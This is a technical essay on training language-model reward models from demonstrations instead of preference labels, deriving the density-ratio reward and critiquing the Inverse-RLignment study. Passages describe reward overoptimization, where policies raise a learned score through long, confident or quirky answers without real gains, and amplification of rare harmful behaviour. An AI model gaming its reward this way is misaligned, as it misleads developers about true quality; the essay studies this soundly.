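# Learning reward models for language models from demonstrations without preference labels

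## Background: reward models, demonstrations and preference labels

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train a language model to write answers that score higher. Most reward models learn from preference labels, which record which of two answers to the same prompt a person or another model judged better. A smaller line of research tries to train reward models from demonstrations instead, which are answers that a person or a stronger model wrote as examples to follow. This approach assumes that each demonstration is better than what the language model would write for the same prompt.

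The assumption greatly reduces the amount of judging needed, but it is sometimes false. Even when it holds, a reward model can satisfy it by relying on the wrong features. Both problems are easier to see when compared with the usual procedure.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. At that stage, it continues prompts but does not reliably answer them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with a question about Germany. Post-training is all the training that comes after this stage. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described a three-step version for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, and later methods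 built on it.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI's contractors supplied demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to give high probability to each token of those demonstrations. The resulting model is the starting policy, where "policy" means a language model seen as a rule for choosing what to write.

The team then trained a reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine model-written answers; a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The team took a fine-tuned language model, removed the layer that outputs tokens, and trained the model to output a single number that is higher for answers the contractors ranked higher.

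The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers to a set of 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the kinds of answer that scored well. The team did not maximize the score alone. Leaving aside an optional term that keeps the policy good at ordinary text prediction, they maximized

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

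where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model, π the policy and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from the first step. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the second term goes by the name of KL penalty. Suppose training has made some answer twenty times as probable as it was under the reference, and β is 0.1. The penalty is then 0.1 × ln 20, about 0.30, and the shift pays only if the answer brings at least that much extra reward. The penalty matters because most of the comparisons behind the reward model came from the fine-tuned policies, and the reward model's scores for text unlike theirs deserve little trust.

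Training recipes have since grown longer. The November 2026 version of Lambert's book describes fine-tuning sets of around a million examples, several rounds of training, and a large stage of reinforcement learning against verifiers, which are automatic correctness checks such as unit tests. Verifiers remove the need for a learned reward wherever answers are right or wrong, but they cannot measure tone or the usefulness of advice. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made verifier training popular, therefore combined verifiers with preference-trained reward models.

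### One prompt, two kinds of record

*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) uses the example prompt "What is the color of the sky?" A demonstration pairs this prompt with one answer, "The color of the sky is blue." It doesn't show what a bad answer looks like or how much worse it would be. SFT splits the demonstration into a series of prediction tasks. The model learns to produce "The" from the prompt, then "color" from the prompt and "The", and so on to the end of the answer.

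A preference label for the same prompt requires two answers and a judgment of which is better. Suppose the policy wrote "The color of the sky is blue" on one attempt and "The sky has a color that many people enjoy" on another, and a contractor marked the first as better. The record then contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The label is just as valid if both answers are poor. In InstructGPT's data, both answers came from OpenAI's own models, so stylistic differences between human and machine writing could not determine which one was preferred.

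Researchers disagree about whether demonstrations or preference labels are easier to get, and Sun and van der Schaar have made points on both sides. In 2024 they argued that preference labels are noisy and expensive, and that private data often cannot be sent to outside annotators. Ouyang and colleagues provide some support for the claim about noise, since their trained contractors agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons. Yet in their 2025 survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar concede that people are usually better at choosing between two answers than at writing one, and that asking users for ideal answers at scale is too expensive. The case for demonstrations is therefore strongest where they already exist as a by-product of work, such as doctors' prescriptions in patient records or the logs of expert support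 staff.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

To turn verdicts into scores, developers borrow a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It takes the chance that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ to be

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the verdict the labeler actually gave:

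loss = −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ).

If the reward model scores the winning answer about the sky 1.2 and the losing answer 0.4, the difference of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of 0.69 that the winner is preferred, and a loss of 0.37. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. When the winner leads by 5 or more, the magnitude is below 0.01. A pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore has almost no effect on training, which matters when choosing losing answers.

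The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged and the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. A policy's answer could score above zero, better than the average demonstration, because preference training doesn't require the reward model to score demonstrations highest.

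Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, uses the same loss without a separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective has a known form,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's. What remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

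loss = −log σ( β log [π(winner | x) / π_ref(winner | x)] − β log [π(loser | x) / π_ref(loser | x)] ).

DPO replaces the reward model's scores with the policy's own probabilities. It is simple and needs little compute, but its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. The loss can therefore fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Lambert judges that reinforcement learning performs slightly better in controlled comparisons, though the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of method.

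### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Researchers learned rewards without preference labels before language-model assistants existed. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that an agent's observed behaviour would maximize. Abbeel and Ng built on this idea in a 2004 paper on learning from an expert's demonstrations. Many rewards can fit the same behaviour, so each method needs a further assumption to choose one. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

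Instead of learning a reward, one could copy the expert directly, as SFT does. Robotics researchers had long known this method as behaviour cloning. Its standard flaw is that the learner trains only on situations the expert got into, so after one mistake it faces an unfamiliar situation where another is more likely. In the classical bound that Sun and van der Schaar cite in their survey, the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length, compared with linear growth for a learner that trains on the situations it reaches itself and has an expert to correct it there. A language model needs only computing time to reach its own situations, since the next situation is just the text so far plus one more token, but it lacks the expert or a score that could replace one.

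Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, gets its reward from a classifier called the discriminator. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's and updating the learner to produce behaviour that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's. Ho and Ermon used the discriminator as a means to train an imitator, whereas the goal of inverse reinforcement learning proper is to learn the reward function itself.

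For language models, Sun and van der Schaar write the reward as log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that an answer is a demonstration. An answer with D = 0.9 gets a reward of about 2.2, compared with 0 for D = 0.5 and about −2.2 for D = 0.1. If the discriminator is perfectly trained, the reward is the logarithm of a density ratio, which is the answer's probability under the demonstrator divided by its probability under the policy.

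Ho and Ermon's cycle updates the reward whenever the policy changes, whereas the standard pipeline freezes the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. Refitting keeps the discriminator up to date with the policy's current outputs, but this kind of adversarial training is unstable and takes a lot of compute, and much of the work on language models consists of attempts to use less of it.

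### Using a reward model, and finding out whether it works

The easiest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which requires no further training of the policy. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Researchers like it as a test of the reward model because the results reflect the scores and not the quirks of a reinforcement-learning run. However, each prompt takes N answers' worth of compute.

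Researchers test whether the chosen answers are better by comparing them with a baseline's. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, paid human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Many later papers use a strong language model as the judge and report how often each side wins. These win rates depend on how ties are counted. In one of the comparisons that Sun and van der Schaar ran with GPT-4 as judge, best-of-N with a preference-trained reward model won 48.6% of the time against plain SFT, tied 26.0% and lost 25.4%. Its win rate is 66% if ties are dropped and 62% if each tie counts as half a win.

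Judge models can also be biased. Lambert notes that GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers and text that resembles its own. The second bias is a problem for research on demonstrations, where the demonstrator is often a strong commercial model. Sun and van der Schaar used GPT-4 both to write their demonstrations and to judge the results, so part of any gain under that judge could come from resembling GPT-4's writing. They also scored answers with publicly available reward models, which at least provides a second measure.

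A reward model that passes these tests can still fail when a policy is optimized against it. Overoptimization means raising the learned reward until true quality stops improving or falls. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task, because the policy does get better at earning the score, but the score no longer matches what people wanted. Typical symptoms are long, confident, unhelpful answers, or rare tokens that the policy repeats because they raise the score.

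Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic demonstrated the effect in 2022, in an experiment that Lambert recounts. They split a set of preference labels in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against the first model. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted similar curves against KL divergence, which the 2025 survey by Sun and van der Schaar reproduces. Gao and colleagues found the same separation between reward scores under best-of-N sampling as under reinforcement learning. The KL penalty slows the process but cannot correct a reward that favors the wrong behavior.

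### Letting the demonstration win

Sun and van der Schaar call training on demonstrations instead of preference labels "alignment from demonstrations". The most direct way to get a reward model from such data keeps most of the preference-learning method but labels each pair by the source of the answers, without anyone comparing them. For each prompt, it treats the demonstration as the preferred answer and an answer from the policy as the rejected one, or negative sample. The pairs can be used with a discriminator, a Bradley–Terry loss or DPO.

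Mainstream practice has moved partly in this direction. According to Lambert, the preference data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, used answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters as the winners and answers from one with 0.6 billion as the losers. Choosing the winner by its source is fairly safe here because the two models differ so much in ability and belong to the same family. Neither condition holds when a human demonstration is compared with an answer from a capable policy.

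It is an open question which answers to pair with the demonstrations as the worse examples. Answers from the untrained starting model are clearly worse than the demonstrations, so the labels are reliable, but the reward model may soon separate these pairs by a wide margin and stop learning from them. Answers from the policy after SFT are closer in quality to the demonstrations, so they could teach finer distinctions. However, more of them are as good as the demonstrations or better, and the rule still labels them as worse.

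A reward model can lower its loss by using any difference between the demonstrations and the model's answers, including differences unrelated to quality. Sun and van der Schaar warn that a demonstrator's choice of verbs or formatting habits can dominate what the reward model learns, so they reject pairing demonstrations directly with the model's answers. They instead propose training the reward model to prefer answers from the policy after SFT over answers from the starting model. Scoring answers by signs of who wrote them is source detection. A reward model could do this almost perfectly, with a very low training loss, and still not help choose between two answers by the same policy, which is the only kind of choice that best-of-N and reinforcement learning use it for.

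## What a reward model learns when the demonstration always wins

Given enough training pairs and a flexible enough network, a reward model trained on pairs in which the demonstration always wins learns how much more likely the demonstrator is to write an answer than the source of the negative samples is. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), most of them researchers at Meta AI, proved this in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, a study of how to train a small model on a stronger model's answers.

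### Deriving the ideal reward

Take a single prompt with a finite number of possible answers. Let p(y) be the probability that the demonstrator writes answer y, and q(y) the probability that the source of negative samples writes it. Assume that both are above zero for every answer. The two sources write independently, so answer i is the winner and answer j the loser with probability p(i) q(j). The average loss is

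L(r) = − Σ p(i) q(j) log σ( r(i) − r(j) ),

where the sum runs over all combinations of i and j. Any two different answers can meet in two ways, with i as the demonstration or with j as the demonstration. Writing d for the score difference r(i) − r(j), their joint contribution to the loss is

− p(i) q(j) log σ(d) − p(j) q(i) log σ(−d).

This expression has a single minimum, where its derivative is zero:

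p(i) q(j) σ(−d) = p(j) q(i) σ(d).

Since σ(d)/σ(−d) equals e^d, the best difference is

d = log [ p(i) q(j) / ( p(j) q(i) ) ] = log [ p(i)/q(i) ] − log [ p(j)/q(j) ].

It remains to check that one set of scores can give every pair its best difference at the same time. Setting each answer's score to log [p(y)/q(y)] does so, and adding the same constant to all the scores changes nothing. For a prompt x, the ideal reward is therefore

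r*(x, y) = log [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ] + c(x).

This is the logarithm of the density ratio plus a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. The constant doesn't affect best-of-N or the best policy under a KL penalty, because both depend only on differences in score between answers to the same prompt. But we can't tell which of two answers is better by comparing a score of 3 on one prompt with a score of 1 on another.

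Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, derived the same formula while studying which comparison data the Bradley–Terry model can represent exactly. They showed that it always can when the winner and the loser are drawn independently from two separate sources. Human judgments may not fit the model, since people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The model therefore fits demonstration pairs better than it fits many human judgments, but only because of how developers build the pairs.

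### The same ratio from a classifier

If a discriminator sees equally many answers from each source, the correct probability that an answer is a demonstration is

D*(y) = p(y) / ( p(y) + q(y) ).

Dividing D* by 1 − D* leaves p(y)/q(y), so log D* − log(1 − D*) is again the log density ratio. In the network that Sun and van der Schaar describe, this is the logit, the network's output before the sigmoid turns it into a probability. The classifier's version has no free constant. Developers can also turn D into a reward in other ways.

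The two losses have the same ideal solution but can perform differently in practice. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, training a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on answers from GPT-5 Chat. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average score on the main test set was 48.9 for the pairwise loss, 47.9 for the classifier loss, and 47.5 for fine-tuning on the answers alone. This may be because the pairwise loss cancels anything that depends only on the prompt, whereas the classifier has to learn to ignore it.

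### An example with two kinds of answer

Ma and colleagues illustrate the formula with a prompt that has only two kinds of answer, A and B. The demonstrator writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the policy, which supplies the negative samples, writes A 20% of the time and B 80%.

On average, 64 out of 100 pairs have A as the demonstration and B as the negative sample, and 4 have the reverse. In the other 32, both answers are of the same kind, so these pairs don't affect the scores. A wins 16 times as often as B when the two are compared, so the ideal reward gap is log 16, or about 2.77. The density ratios give the same gap, since A's score is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and B's is log(0.2/0.8), about −1.39.

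The calculation doesn't depend on whether A is better than B. The reward gap is 2.77 whether A stands for correct answers and B for mistakes, or A stands for answers that open with a compliment and B for answers that don't.

### Training a policy on the ratio

Suppose a developer now freezes this reward and trains the policy on it with a KL penalty of weight β. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If the reference is the same policy that wrote the negative samples, the result is

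π*(y) ∝ q(y) [ p(y)/q(y) ]^(1/β).

At β = 1, q cancels and the result is p, the demonstrator's distribution. A larger β leaves the policy between its starting point and the demonstrator, while a smaller β pushes it past the demonstrator.

In the example, the policy's odds of writing A instead of B start at 1 to 4, and training multiplies them by 16^(1/β).

| β | Odds of A to B after training | Share of A |
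|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% |
| 0.5 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |

Best-of-N can also overshoot. Eight samples from the original policy include at least one of kind A 83% of the time, and the reward model then always scores a sample of kind A highest.

These figures change if the reference differs from the source of the negative samples. Suppose the negative samples come from the original policy, but the reference is an SFT policy that already matches the demonstrator's 80–20 split. The odds of A then start at 4 to 1, and even β = 1 raises them to 64 to 1, because the reward still compensates for a shortage of A that SFT has already corrected.

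### When going beyond the demonstrator helps

If A is a correct answer and B a mistake, choosing A more often than the demonstrator does is an improvement. At β = 0.5 the policy makes mistakes 1.5% of the time, compared with the demonstrator's 20%. This works when the two sources differ mainly in quality and further change in the same direction keeps helping.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, tested the idea with teachers whose token probabilities were available, so they could calculate the log ratio without training a reward model. The student was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the teachers were copies of it trained by reinforcement learning with verifiers on mathematics or code. At β = 1 the student roughly matched its teacher, as the formula predicts. At β = 0.8 it beat the teacher, averaging 48.0% against 46.0% on four mathematics benchmarks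 and 62.1% against 61.2% on three code benchmarks. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%, so stopping the teacher's training early doesn't fully explain the student's lead.

These conditions were favourable because teacher and student had started as the same network, so the ratio mostly captured what the teacher had learned from the verifiers. When the student was a smaller model, Yang and colleagues got better results by dividing by the probabilities of the teacher's own earlier version instead of the student's, which removed differences that came only from the two models' sizes. Even in the favourable case, raising β further to 0.67 could make training unstable and lower accuracy, and answers kept getting longer.

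The best strength is also hard to predict. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, used the same kind of student and teachers and found that β = 0.8 improved mathematics from 46.3% to 47.5% but lowered code from 62.6% to 61.7%. Code scored highest, at 63.6%, with β = 0.67. They argue that using a single setting for all tokens magnifies a few extreme ratios along with the useful ones, and they reduce the extra push on tokens where student and teacher disagree. Both teams could measure the effect of each setting because mathematics and code can be checked automatically. For open-ended advice, a developer would need another trustworthy measure of quality to know when to stop.

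### How a rare quirk becomes common

The reward depends on the ratio of two probabilities, so a habit can earn a high reward even if the demonstrator rarely shows it. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of demonstrations but only 0.01% of the policy's answers, a ratio of 100. At β = 1, the trained policy would use the phrase in 1% of its answers, like the demonstrator, but at β = 0.5 it would use it in about half.

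*Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in 2025, uses this effect. The method multiplies the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's next-token scores by 1 + α, which plays the role of 1/β. It works token by token, so it only approximates the formula for whole answers. In one test, Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. About 1 in 10,000 of the model's answers to an unrelated question about a husband were harmful. With α = 0.3, or a β of about 0.77, the rate rose to 1 in 30.

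Goodfire wanted to expose such behaviour so that developers could find it before releasing a model. Training a policy on a demonstration-derived reward with a small β would exaggerate it by accident. A few careless or eccentric demonstrations may do little harm in SFT, which copies them at roughly their original rate, but much more harm in this kind of training.

### How the reward depends on the negative samples

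The negative samples supply the denominator of the ratio, so changing them changes the reward even if the demonstrations stay the same. Suppose the policy in the two-answer example improves until it writes A half the time, and the developer refits the reward model using the policy's new answers as negatives. The reward gap between A and B falls from 2.77 to 1.39. It falls to 0.29 when the policy writes A 75% of the time. At 80% the policy matches the demonstrator, so both answers get the same reward and best-of-N chooses between them at random.

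If the policy goes on to produce A 90% of the time, the gap becomes −0.81 and the reward favours B. Where B is a mistake, the refitted reward pushes the policy to make more mistakes, until it makes as many as the demonstrator. Refitting the reward therefore trains the policy to imitate the demonstrator, while a frozen reward keeps favouring A however common A becomes. Mixing the policy's older outputs into the negative samples also changes how often the policy is trained to produce A.

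The signal also becomes harder to estimate as it weakens. At 75%, A wins only 57% of its comparisons with B, so the reward model needs many pairs to detect the difference. The reinforcement-learning algorithm can then amplify estimation errors. Ma and colleagues used GRPO, which scores a group of answers to the same prompt and divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. This scales small differences up to the usual size, even when they are mostly estimation error.

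When the sources hardly overlap, the scores become extreme instead. If the policy writes A only 1% of the time, the gap is about 6, and at 0.01% it is 10.6. If the policy never writes A, no finite gap is best, because A never loses to B and a wider gap always lowers the loss. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that both sources can write every answer. Language models give almost any text a tiny probability, but a long demonstration will almost never appear among the negative samples. In a finite training set, the network can therefore push the loss towards zero using any feature that separates the two groups. Ye and colleagues blame such easy separation for the weaker results they got when they skipped SFT before this kind of training.

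Harder negative samples don't necessarily solve this. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues found that when losing answers were too easy or too hard to beat, some items were poorly connected by comparisons, which tended to make the learned scores less accurate. They could keep the target reward the same by adjusting the winning answers, but a developer with a fixed set of demonstrations can't, so changing the negative samples changes both what the reward model should learn and how well it can learn it.

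### Style and content in one score

If one treats an answer as a combination of content and style, its log density ratio splits into two parts:

log [ p(content) / q(content) ] + log [ p(style | content) / q(style | content) ].

When the demonstrator and the policy produce the same content equally often, the first part is zero and the reward measures style alone. Style can also dominate when the demonstrator really is better. Suppose the demonstrator is right 90% of the time and the policy 80%, and the demonstrator uses bullet points in 90% of answers and the policy in 30%, whether or not the answer is right. Being correct then adds log 2.25, about 0.81, to the reward, while using bullet points adds log 21, about 3.04. A wrong answer in bullet points therefore scores 2.23 higher than a correct answer in plain paragraphs. A perfectly trained reward model would give exactly these scores, so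 they aren't a training error.

### What human labels estimate instead

Training on preference labels uses the same loss, but the winner and the loser usually come from the same model, and a person picks the winner. If labelers prefer A to B 75% of the time, the reward gap that minimizes the loss is log(0.75/0.25), about 1.10. The policy's probabilities cancel because they determine how often A and B are compared but not which one wins. If the policy goes from writing A 20% of the time to 50%, the gap stays at 1.10, whereas the same change halved the gap in the demonstration-derived reward.

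Pukdee and colleagues prove a general version of this. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss brings the predicted preference rates as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the actual rates in the data. If the judgments are circular or otherwise don't fit any set of scores, the result is a compromise that gives more weight to pairs that come up often, so the policy that wrote the answers influences the reward.

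Labelers can have superficial tastes too, and a reward model trained on their preferences will learn them. If they like bullet points, it will reward bullet points. But it won't reward a habit they don't care about. A reward model learned from demonstrations will reward any habit that the demonstrator has and the policy lacks.

Human labels can also define a probability distribution. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) shows that if annotators choose as the model assumes, the best-fitting model is the annotator's "implicit preference distribution". This describes which answers the annotator favours, which may be quite different from the answers the annotator would write. The approach fails when two annotators with conflicting preferences label the data and the model represents them as a single annotator. Demonstrators who disagree do not cause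 this failure in the density-ratio theorem, because p is then the mixture of their habits. At β = 1 the policy reproduces that mixture, but at a smaller β it favours the demonstrator whose habits were rarest in the original policy relative to the demonstrations.

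## Inverse-RLignment: which texts serve as good and bad examples

The main design decision in this kind of training is whose answers to use as winners and losers, since the reward depends on that choice. In an early systematic study of it, *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) trained reward models on three combinations of texts. Only the combination without demonstrations worked, while the two that used demonstrations as the good examples made a policy's selected answers worse.

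*Inverse-RLignment*, first posted in May 2024, claims to be the first work to align language models from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning. That is hard to defend, because *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024), which also learns a reward from SFT data, appeared the same month, and other researchers had trained text generators against discriminators for years. A clearer contribution is that it compares different pairings of good and bad examples and explains why the obvious ones fail.

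### Two authors in one training set

Sun and van der Schaar use "heterogeneity" for the differences, other than quality, between answers from a strong demonstrator such as GPT-4 and those from a small policy. They picture answers as points on a plane, with quality on the horizontal axis and heterogeneity on the vertical. Training can move the small model's answers only horizontally, because the model's size and design limit how it can change. A classifier can use both axes, and it will rely on whichever more easily separates the demonstrator's answers from the policy's.

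The simplest pairing uses demonstrations as good examples and answers from the initial model, before SFT, as bad ones. The two differ a lot in quality, but also in style.

One could instead compare demonstrations with answers from the SFT policy, to try to teach finer distinctions. Sun and van der Schaar expected this to work worse. SFT has already closed part of the quality gap, so more of the remaining difference comes from who wrote the text.

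Inverse-RLignment therefore proposed using the SFT policy's answers as the good examples and the initial model's answers as the bad ones. Both models have the same architecture and pretraining, so the reward model can't separate their answers by habits that only GPT-4 has. The demonstrations influence the reward model only through their effect on the policy during SFT. The labels are noisy because the initial model will sometimes write the better answer, but the SFT policy's answers should be better on average.

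Another reason to prefer this pairing is that in best-of-N, every candidate the reward model scores comes from the SFT policy. Such candidates appear only as bad examples if the reward model is trained on demonstrations against SFT answers, and don't appear at all if it is trained on demonstrations against the initial model's answers. Preference labels avoid this problem because both answers in a pair normally come from the same model.

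### Models, data and measures

The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with human preference labels that Anthropic released in 2022. It has a Harmless part, where users try to get dangerous or offensive answers, and a Helpful part with ordinary requests. Sun and van der Schaar asked GPT-4 to complete each unfinished conversation. This produced 42,700 demonstrations from 43,800 Helpful training prompts, but only 25,600 from 42,500 Harmless prompts, because OpenAI's content filter blocked many requests. The missing 40% probably included many of the most dangerous prompts, where good demonstrations would have been most useful.

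The policy was GPT-2 for Harmless and Gemma 2B for Helpful, partly because the team had only two graphics cards. After SFT, the initial model and the SFT policy each answered every training prompt. The team then trained a classifier to tell the two sets of answers apart and used its logit as the reward. For comparison, they fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the human labels in HH-RLHF.

The team scored the answers with two publicly available reward models, which it called "golden". As their names indicate, one is a version of GPT-2 and the other a version of Gemma 2B. They were about as small as the policies and belonged to the same families, which is a reason for some caution about their scores.

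Before building any reward model, the team compared ways of training the policy in a single step. On both tasks, the golden models gave higher scores to DPO with demonstrations as winners and the initial model's answers as losers than to DPO on the human preference labels. SFT on the answers humans preferred in HH-RLHF made almost no difference. These results favour the demonstrations, but they don't show that demonstrations are a better kind of data than preference labels, because GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations while older and weaker models wrote the answers in HH-RLHF. The comparison therefore changed the quality of the winning answers as well as the type of data.

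DPO worked with the same pairs that produced a poor reward model, probably because DPO trains the policy itself. Learning from these pairs to write more like GPT-4 usually improves the policy, even if much of what it learns is style. A separate reward model has to rank answers that GPT-4 didn't write, so learning to recognize GPT-4's writing is of little use to it.

### What happened when the reward models chose

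The clearest evidence comes from best-of-N on the Harmless task. The table shows the golden model's average score for the chosen answers and how often they beat an answer the policy generated without random sampling.

| Good examples / bad examples | Score, N = 2 | Score, N = 10 | Score, N = 50 | Win rate, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT policy / initial model | 1.90 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 80.5% |
| Demonstrations / initial model | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 19.3% |
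| Demonstrations / SFT policy | 1.66 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 16.7% |
| Human preference labels | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.06 | 73.5% |

A reward model that ignored quality would in effect choose at random, so the score would stay flat as N, the number of answers to choose from, grew. Both reward models trained on demonstrations did worse than that, choosing worse answers as N grew.

Part of the reason may be that GPT-4's demonstrations scored no better than the SFT policy's answers, averaging 1.70 against 1.79 on the same scale, so rewarding resemblance to GPT-4 should lower the score. This can't be the whole explanation, since the chosen answers scored far below GPT-4's own average. The classifiers had probably also learned signs of authorship that tend to appear in poor answers when GPT-2 produces them.

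Sun and van der Schaar predicted more specifically that the SFT policy would be a worse source of negative samples than the initial model. Their results only weakly support this. The SFT policy scored lower at every N, but the differences are within the reported uncertainty.

The pairing of SFT policy and initial model, by contrast, kept improving up to N = 50 and ended well above the demonstrator. It also beat the preference-trained reward model, whose score had stopped rising by N = 30.

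### Is it as good as preference labels?

GPT-4 then compared the answers that the two better reward models had chosen. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and an answer won only if it was picked both times. On Harmless, the demonstration-derived reward won 42% of comparisons, tied 35% and lost 23%. On Helpful, it won 32%, tied 30% and lost 38%. Sun and van der Schaar conclude that the demonstration-derived reward matches the preference-trained one.

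"Matches" is generous, since the demonstration-derived reward did better than the preference-trained one on Harmless but worse on Helpful. If the reported uncertainties are standard errors, the deficit on Helpful is a little over twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not decisive. On that task, selecting responses with either reward won more than 93% of comparisons with plain SFT, which uses no selection. On Harmless, the demonstration-derived reward won 68% of comparisons with plain SFT, while the preference-trained one won 49%.

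The preference-trained reward model was also at a disadvantage because it learned from human judgments of other models' answers but had to rank answers by GPT-2 or Gemma. The demonstration-trained reward model had trained on answers from the same policy it later ranked. Sun and van der Schaar themselves warn in their 2025 survey that reward models trained on responses from outdated or mismatched models can perform worse. A fairer baseline would have used preference labels on the SFT policy's own answers. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the result on Harmless comes from the demonstrations and how much from better-matched training data.

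GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, which adds a further bias that affects the two reward models unequally. Both chose from the same SFT policy's answers, so their candidates started with the same amount of GPT-4's style. But the demonstration-derived reward favours answers that SFT made more likely, and SFT trained on GPT-4's text, so this reward will tend to select the most GPT-4-like candidates. There is no particular reason to expect the same from a reward model trained on human labels of older models' answers. However, the golden models do agree about Harmless.

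The head-to-head comparison also used only best-of-N. An appendix reports that the reward from the SFT policy and the initial model helped whichever method optimized the policy. But best-of-N can only return text the SFT policy already writes, while reinforcement learning can move the policy towards text that neither model would have produced, where the classifier has no training examples. The selection pressure may also have been milder than the paper suggests. The paper puts the distance from the SFT policy at about 10 nats of KL divergence, but best-of-N moves a policy by at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 nats for N = 1,000, the largest N for which the paper gives a running time.

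GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was a weak model by 2024 standards. The team capped answers at 48 tokens on Harmless and 128 on Helpful. A short, bland reply can do well on a test of harmlessness, so the stronger result comes from the easier task. The experiment shows that a reward model trained without preference labels can compete with one trained on them when the language model is small, but not that it would do as well for a capable assistant, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

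### What the reward can add to SFT

The pairing of SFT policy and initial model has an unusual property. Both sources are language models that the developer owns, so their probabilities are available and the ideal reward needs no training. By the density-ratio argument it is

r(x, y) = log π_SFT(y | x) − log π_init(y | x).

Under this formula, an answer earns a high reward if SFT made it much more probable. Sun and van der Schaar tested the formula directly on Harmless, and it did slightly better than the classifier, scoring 2.38 against 2.33 at N = 50. They kept the classifier because it can be a small addition to one language model, while the formula requires two or three full models in memory.

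The formula also shows how little the demonstrations can contribute beyond SFT. Suppose GPT-4 checks its arithmetic in every demonstration, but the small model never learns to do so. SFT has then hardly changed the probability of a check, so the reward for checking is close to zero. Pairing the demonstrations directly with the model's answers would reward the check, along with everything else that distinguishes GPT-4. The proposed pairing removes many irrelevant differences, but it also removes useful ones, because it discards every difference that SFT failed to teach.

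It also doesn't remove style altogether, because SFT copies style too. Suppose SFT raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 70% and the share with bullet points from 30% to 80%, and that the two are independent. Being correct then adds 0.44 to the reward, and using bullet points adds 2.23. If the developer trains the SFT policy on this reward with a KL penalty of β = 1, the share of correct answers rises to 78% and the share with bullet points to 97%. The policy moves further in the direction SFT had already moved it, and moves furthest where SFT had the largest effect. Goodfire used the same operation to expose rare bad behaviour.

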